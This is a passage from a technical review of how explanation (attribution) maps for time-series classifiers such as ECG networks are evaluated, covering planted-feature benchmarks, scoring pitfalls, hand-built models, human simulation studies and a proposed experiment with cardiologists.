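Baer and colleagues point out that the scores measure different things, because a map can mark points that affect the output without covering the whole planted feature. For example, a network can recognise a level shift from the two jumps at its ends. A map that marks only those jumps would be faithful but have low recall, because it leaves out the points in between.

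This does not explain why class 0 has the higher degradation scores. Erasing part of a weak wave makes it weaker, so the series should still look like class 0, whereas erasing part of a strong wave should make the series look less like class 1. If the networks used only the wave, class 1 should have the higher degradation scores.

The networks may also have told the classes apart partly by the level of background noise. Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training. If they did this separately for each series, a strong wave would shrink the surrounding noise, because standardising divides every reading by the series' overall standard deviation. For sine waves of 60 points, the variance before standardisation is about 1.2 with an amplitude of 1 (class 0) and 1.8 with an amplitude of 2 (class 1). After standardisation, the background noise would have a standard deviation of 0.91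 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1.

This would explain the reversal. Setting the largest background readings of a class 0 series to zero would make its background quieter, like that of class 1, so the output would fall. A map that marked those readings would score well on the perturbation test but match the planted wave poorly. Nobody has tested this explanation, but scaling all series by the same factor and retraining the networks would be an easy way to do it. Baer later warned that a model may exploit unintended differences in signal statistics instead of the planted feature.

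The perturbation score could also be wrong. Ismail and colleagues replaced each method's top-ranked readings and found that the methods whose replaced readings caused the steepest loss of accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall. Crude replacements are unlikely to explain this, because the new values came from the original background distribution. But the comparison cannot show which score was wrong, because nobody had checked what the networks used.

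### The model may not use the whole feature

The main objection to planted features is that a model's accuracy does not prove it uses them. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an image network that reached 100% training accuracy on a task where the planted features were objects in the centre and at the edge. The paper's test indicated that the network used only the objects at the edge. A map that correctly ignored the centre would therefore have a lower recall score. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites other experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the features planted for them.

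The objection also applies to the founding benchmark. Suppose the fixed box covers 30 of the 50 channels for 30 time steps. A network could add up all 1,500 readings from those steps without distinguishing between channels. The box shifts the sum up or down by 900. If the background noise is independent with standard deviation 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 39, so the network would be almost perfectly accurate.

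Its gradient would be zero outside the box's time steps and equal for all 50 channels within them. Ismail and colleagues counted this blurred pattern as a failure, but here it would be a faithful map. Even a box of 15 channels by 15 steps would not force the network to select channels, because the box would shift the sum over all channels by 225, compared with noise of about 27. Their results therefore do not show how much of the blurring came from the attribution methods and how much from the networks.

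Accuracy did not guarantee a good score in the 2025 study either. On pulses of different heights, InceptionTime was right 72% of the time and ResNet 90%, but InceptionTime's gradient maps for class 1 scored 0.75 and ResNet's scored 0.31. ResNet may have used something besides the pulse.

The tester must also decide what belongs in the right answer. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model receives 96 readings from each of four channels and forecasts the next 24. The series contain a repeating cycle, which the benchmark leaves out of the right answer because the tested model learns the cycle's shape separately. A different forecaster might read the cycle directly from the input, and a faithful map of that forecaster would score lower for highlighting the cycle.

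*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's output. As with suppressors, the second is the right standard for faithfulness. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) objects both to comparisons with an ideal explanation and to tests of the model's sensitivity, and proposes a measure that needs neither.

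If a model uses only part of a planted feature, precision is a fairer score than recall, because a map that marks only the part in use can still have perfect precision. But precision is also unfair if the model uses the background, so the tester has to find out what the model uses.

### Models built by hand

Researchers who write a model themselves know which inputs it uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this with series of 50 channels and 50 time steps. Their model returned the sum of the squares of certain channels at certain times, and zero at all other times. Occlusion, permutation, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values all had precision between 0.99 and 1.00, but their recall was only 0.14 to 0.16. Dynamask had a precision of 0.99 and higher recall, at 0.58 when few channels mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did.

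The low recall probably comes from the scoring method, not from a serious failure of the maps. In a sum of squares, a reading of 3 contributes 9 and a reading of 1 contributes 1. Occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give exactly these scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged recall over all cut-offs in that range, so their recall score is roughly the average relevant score divided by the largest one. If 100 normally distributed readings matter, this ratio is about 0.14. The maps had low recall because they correctly scored some relevant readings higher than others, whereas Dynamask pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, which suits a test that labels each reading as either relevant or not.

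On a trained network with planted features, precision fell to 0.63 for occlusion, 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.88 for Dynamask. The methods may work less well on a trained network, or the network may not have used exactly the planted features. The hand-built model avoids the second problem.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer image network by hand so it counted pixels of particular colours. Integrated gradients failed their test with a black baseline, but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

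They also used this network to check perturbation tests against the truth. One test inserts pixels in order of importance, and its ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02. For a test that deletes pixels, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. At least on images, perturbation scores can be misleading even when the planted answer is certain to be right.

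Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built model may not behave like a trained one. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises a similar concern about testing on simple, transparent models, since most attribution methods are meant for opaque ones. It adds that someone has to work out the right answer separately for each type of model.

### Interventions on a trained model

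Another option is to train a model normally and then measure what it uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started with artificial pictures of birds made of separate parts, such as wings and a beak. They reduced each bird to a silhouette and recorded the distance from its centre to each point on its outline, which gave a series of up to 1,251 points. To measure how much the wings mattered, they removed them from the picture, traced the outline again and ran the model on the new series:

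Importance of a part = f(original series) − f(series without the part)

The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered series were familiar to the model. This avoids the main weakness of perturbation tests on real signals. The classifier had an F1-score of only 0.63, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this does not matter because the right answer comes from the model's own behaviour. They tested nine attribution methods across images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations.

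The formula is occlusion applied to whole parts, so it fails in the same way. If either the wings or the tail alone is enough to recognise a bird, the "right answer" gives both a score of zero. In a time series, removing the wings can also shorten the outline and shift the points that come after them, so the output might change because of the shift instead of the missing wings.

The intervention can be simpler for a planted pulse because the tester still has the background without it. They can remove the pulse, move it or change its height, and check whether the model's output changes. They should also vary the noise level while keeping the pulse the same. A model that responds to the pulse but not to the noise is suitable for the test.

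### Planted shortcuts

A tester can also plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the map reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a model on images of dogs and birds in which the background revealed the label. The attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds, but people who saw the maps were unsure whether the model was reliable and did not reject it outright. A faithful map may therefore not be enough to make users notice a shortcut.

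The maps may be less useful when nobody knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested maps on medical images of knees and of bones used to estimate age. The model had learned to associate a small tag in the images with one class, and the paper compared maps of the same images with and without the tag. A doctor looking at ordinary images would have no reason to make this comparison unless they already suspected a tag.

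The same test would work on ECGs. A tester could add a tiny spike before the P wave in every training recording of one diagnosis. Adding the spike to other recordings would then show whether the model had learned to use it. If the model's diagnosis changes but the map does not mark the spike, the map has missed something known to matter. A constant electrical hum would test a time map less well, because it has no single location in time.

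### From synthetic series to real ones

Methods that do well on synthetic data do not reliably do well on real signals. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods on both. For synthetic data, it measured AUPRC against planted features. For real data, it kept only the points that a map ranked highest, trained new models on them, and averaged the models' accuracy over different numbers of points. Higher is better in every column.

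| Method | Synthetic: SeqComb-UV | Synthetic: LowVar | Real: sleep EEG | Real: engines | Real: animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.08 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 67.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.55 | 67.2 | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.73 | 83.2 | 93.7 | 63.7 |
| TimeX++ | 0.85 | 0.95 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 73.2 |

Integrated gradients did much worse than TimeX++, a method designed for time series, on both synthetic datasets. It did much better than TimeX++ on EEGs and engine recordings, but worse than random on animal sounds. Some of these reversals may be due to the change of test, because the test for real data relies on retrained models, as ROAR does. Pandey and colleagues also propose their own model, TimeSliver, which came first on all seven datasets.

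Synthetic data can also hide a known weakness of methods that follow signal height. A pulse with a height of 2 in noise with a standard deviation of 1 is one of the highest parts of the series, so such a method could pass the synthetic test and still miss a raised ST segment on an ECG.

Some benchmarks use real signals and have experts supply the answer. *TimeSAE* (2026) uses an arrhythmia dataset in which the QRS interval counts as the correct explanation. This measures how plausible an explanation is to experts, because nobody inserted the QRS complex as a known answer or established that the model relies on it alone.

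A more relevant test would add a known feature to real recordings. To test a method for explaining a hospital's ischaemia-detection network, someone could take normal ECGs, raise the ST segment by 0.1 millivolts in half of them, and train the same type of network to tell the two groups apart. The R peak would still be the tallest part of the trace, and neighbouring readings would still be correlated. Suppose raising or lowering the ST segment changes the new network's output, but altering the R peak does not. If the map marks the R peak anyway, the tester has good reason not to trust the method on the hospital's network. If the map marks the ST segment, the method has passed the test for one feature in one network, but the hospital's network may use a different feature.

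## Testing whether people understand the model better

An attribution map may pass every test so far and correctly mark the ST segment as the part of an ECG that a network relies on. But the map shows only the location, so a cardiologist still has to work out whether the network responds to a raised, lowered or sloping segment, and may get this wrong.

### Forward simulation

Forward simulation tests whether people have worked out the model's rule. The researcher shows them an input and its explanation, hides the model's output and asks them to predict it. The score is the share of predictions that match the output, even when the output is wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. With an ECG, they might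 predict whether the network would still report ischaemia if the ST segment were 0.1 millivolts lower.

Experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. The same paper warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation. When they do, a good score is weak evidence of how much the explanation would help a person.

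People can also predict a model's output from a superficial cue in the explanation. In the study of a network that infers sex from ECGs, most of the maps for women were almost entirely dark. Someone who learned that a dark map means "female" could predict many outputs without knowing how the network uses the heartbeat. A sound test needs maps that don't reveal the output on their own.

### An experiment with 200 people

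In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to measure how much a map's correctness matters to its reader. Earlier experiments had used images, which people can often interpret without the map. In one of these, Colin and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people could predict the model's output.

Each series had 200 points and combined a random walk, which drifts up and down by chance, with a peak or valley 30 points long at a random place. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The random walk produced bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to spot without help. The researchers used no real model and presented the true class as an AI's decision.

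A heat map highlighted part of each curve. It showed where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the answer. For one group, the highlighted region matched the true one, apart from noise that made the map look realistic. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the region sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true one. The 70% overlap required a shift of nine points.

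The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's decision after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Overlap with the true region | People | Average test accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
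| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons. They treated a drop of 0.10, or two extra errors in 20, as the smallest that would matter.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Accuracy fell |
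| 55% against 100% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Accuracy fell |
| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | Any fall is smaller than 0.10 |

They suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do no more harm. But the results also fit a steady decline that stops when people are guessing. People's accuracy fell by about the same amount from 100% to 85% as from 85% to 70%. At 70%, it was already so close to guessing that it could fall by only about 0.04 more, so ruling out a further drop of 0.10 was almost guaranteed.

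Of the 51 people shown fully correct maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others did little better than chance, a split that the averages don't show. When the maps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task at all.

A shift of nine points did a lot of damage even though most of the peak was still inside the highlighted region. One possible reason is that a region shifted to the right of a peak contains mostly a falling line, and one shifted to the left contains mostly a rising line. For a valley, it is the reverse. The direction of the shift was random, so anyone who judged by the slope would have been guessing. In the 70% group, 37 of the 50 people named a wrong feature, a category that includes trends.

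Real maps may well be this inaccurate. In the comparison of 13 methods on ECGs, the one with the best worst-case result put 63.8% of its positive scores on the ST segment for ischaemia, which would fall between the two lowest levels here. That placement is rough because real maps scatter their errors differently. A cardiologist who sees two thirds of an ST segment highlighted may also recognise what the map highlights, which the participants could not do with an abstract curve.

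### Predicting, explaining and feeling sure

Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct maps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to use a visual cue without understanding the rule, and others may have understood it but been unable to describe it. With 85% overlap, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them got at least 16 predictions right. Across all groups, about one participant in nine described the highlighting but not the curve.

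People were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but mostly hardly at all when they were not. If a hospital asked its doctors whether a map helped them understand a network, their answers would therefore be least informative when the map was wrong.

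The experiment has three main limitations. The participants were lay people solving an abstract puzzle, so it is unclear how much expertise would help. The simulated AI followed one simple rule and was always right, so a map that correctly explained the AI also correctly explained the task. Every group saw a map, so the results cannot show whether a bad map is worse than none. People in the 55% group may have ignored a useless map, or it may have distracted them from the peak they needed to see.

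### Operators in a pulp mill and a mine

Experts who know the process can predict a model's forecast without understanding the model. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with 14 control-room operators, six from paper pulp production and eight from mining. A transformer model predicted a key measurement for each process. A dashboard showed the forecast and each sensor's importance and recent readings.

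For the forward simulation, the researchers covered the forecast with a piece of paper. Each operator pointed to where they thought the line would go and stated the expected rise or fall. Only four used the explanations to do this. (The paper reports 2 of 7 in the pulp process and 2 of 6 in the mining process, but these totals do not match the sizes of the groups.) The others looked at their usual sensors and predicted the process itself, as they do every day.

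Those operators could still match the model. Suppose the model forecasts "up" or "down" and is right 90% of the time, while an operator who knows nothing about the model is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing right and wrong forecasts among the hidden ones. If half are wrong, the same operator agrees with the model in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of cases, and only someone who knows something about the model can do better.

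The study does not report how often the operators' predictions were correct, so it does not show how well they understood the model. It did find a practical cause of the human-trust gap that a test of faithfulness alone would have missed. All eight mining operators struggled to find the information they wanted, and follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally use.

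### Adding text written by a language model

If readers struggle to interpret a chart, a language model could describe it for them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with seven explanation charts and 128 participants recruited online in August 2026. The charts covered text, tables and one image, but no time series. Each participant rated every chart twice, once on its own and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

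On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, with the largest rise (0.53) for a heat map of a faulty circuit board. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often.

These are gains in perceived understanding. Participants did not have to predict an output or find an error, so the study did not test how well they actually understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts or may only have made them feel that they did. In their statistical analysis, the gain in perceived understanding accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust, but a false sense of understanding could produce the same pattern.

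Some details make the illusion plausible. The text for the circuit board claimed that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives people a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works. The published example is well over 100 words long, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text or read it instead of studying the chart. A comparison with equally long but uninformative text would help show how much of the effect came from the content.

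A text explanation can also be wrong because the attribution map misrepresents the network or the language model misreads the map. If an unfaithful map highlights the P wave, a fluent paragraph about atrial activity would make the mistake more convincing.

### Shapes, rules and altered series

Other explanation formats are meant to give readers the rule they would have to infer from an attribution map. Researchers often call these formats readable but have seldom tested them with people.

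#### Recurring shapes

A shapelet shows readers which pattern matters and where it occurs. However, *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) notes that shapelets are closely related to saliency maps and that others have questioned whether the shapes an algorithm learns are interpretable.

The best evidence from human studies for explaining models with shapes comes from work on heart sounds. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) describes a network that fits the line diagrams doctors learn for heart murmurs, such as a rise and fall in loudness for a narrowed aortic valve. Seven medical students reviewed 40 cases. After seeing the explanation, they trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases with a murmur diagram, 8 of 13 with a map over time and 5 of 13 with a map over time and frequency. Six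 of the seven students found the diagrams most convincing.

This is evidence about trust, and the researchers included only cases in which the AI was right. One student thought a murmur's loudness was level until the diagram showed it rising and falling. Such a diagram is useful when it is right, but it could be harmful when it is wrong. The maps also came from a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. Because the diagram is part of how the network makes its prediction, the approach cannot explain a network that a hospital already has.

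#### Rules and segments

In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) turn attribution scores into rules that give a time and a range of values. For example, a rule might predict ischaemia if the reading at step 40 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Unlike an attribution map, the rule shows which values support the prediction. But it starts from the points that an attribution method ranked highest, so it can inherit the method's mistakes. It may also stop working if the heartbeat arrives a few steps later.

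Mozolewski and colleagues call the rules "human-readable" and judge them by how many series they cover, how reliably they match the model's class and how short they are. None of these measures shows whether a cardiologist could use a rule to predict the network's next output.

A method can also be called "user-centric" without being tested on users. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a series into segments and scores each one, because people prefer simple explanations to thousands of separate scores. The evaluation used 12 datasets and no participants. Its faithfulness score measures how much the model's confidence falls when the most important segment is reversed in time. The method also uses this score to choose its segments, which gives it an advantage on the test.

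#### Counterfactual series

A counterfactual series could answer the cardiologist's question about the ST segment directly, by showing a similar ECG that has a lower ST segment and that the network classifies as normal. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) found that research on these explanations has mostly concerned algorithms, and that user studies are still needed. In their tests, some methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while others made tiny changes to more than 70% of it. A reader would probably find the widespread tiny changes hard to use, even if both kinds of change altered the model's output.

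Schlegel and Seidl also cite human evaluation as support for the realism of two methods, GLACIER and Time-CF. The abstract of *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Time-CF, mentions only validation on benchmark datasets. In any case, a series can look realistic without helping anyone predict the model's output.

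In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) tested four counterfactual methods on 100 heartbeats. One method failed to produce a valid counterfactual for 40 of the beats, and another failed for 28. When they added noise whose standard deviation was 40% of the series' own, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two methods kept their intended class. The network still classified more than 65% of the original beats correctly under noise three times as strong.

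This fragility matters most when a counterfactual serves as advice, such as a change in diet to lower blood sugar. It matters less when the counterfactual only explains a prediction, because a series that barely crosses the boundary between two classes will inevitably be sensitive to noise. CoMTE, the method that withstood noise best, replaces whole channels with those of a real example from the other class. On a single-channel ECG, the cardiologist would therefore see another heartbeat and have to work out which difference matters.

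### The missing experiment

No study described here combines domain experts, a real model and attribution maps known to be correct or incorrect. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. This would show whether experts notice when a correct map reveals a bad model. ECGs would suit such an experiment.

The researchers would train two networks to detect ischaemia. One would learn from ordinary recordings. The other would learn from recordings in which every ischaemic ECG also has a tiny artificial spike before the P wave. By changing the ST segment and the spike separately, they would confirm that the first network relies on the ST segment and the second on the spike. They would then draw the maps themselves, with bands of the same width and colour:

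| Network | Faithful map marks | Unfaithful map marks |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the ST segment | ST segment | Place of the spike |
| Uses the spike | Place of the spike | ST segment |

Each kind of map is faithful to one network and unfaithful to the other, so a map's appearance alone could not explain any difference in how well people predict the outputs. For each network, one additional group would see no map, and another would see a map that only colours the trace by its height.

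Cardiologists would first see ECGs with the network's outputs, then predict its outputs for new ECGs. The network should be wrong on half of the new ones. For the spike network, the errors would come from healthy ECGs with a spike and ischaemic ECGs without one, and for the other network, from ECGs where the ST segment is raised for a harmless reason. A cardiologist who ignored the map and diagnosed the patient would then match the network about half the time, if they were equally accurate on the ECGs it got right and the ones it got wrong.

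The cardiologists would also predict the effect of specific changes to a trace, describe the network's rule, rate their own understanding and decide whether to approve the network for use. If faithful maps work as intended, they should improve the cardiologists' predictions for both networks and make them less likely to approve the spike network. The unfaithful map of the spike network would be falsely reassuring if it raised approval while the accuracy of their predictions stayed near 50%.

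The main obstacle is recruitment. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Eight groups of that size would need 400 cardiologists, whereas the study of operators had 14 participants and the study of medical students had 7. Testing each cardiologist on both networks would halve the number, but anyone who had noticed one shortcut would look for another. A more realistic first study would use only the spike network and compare a faithful map, an unfaithful map and no map. That would take about 150 people, who could include trainee cardiologists and ECG technicians.
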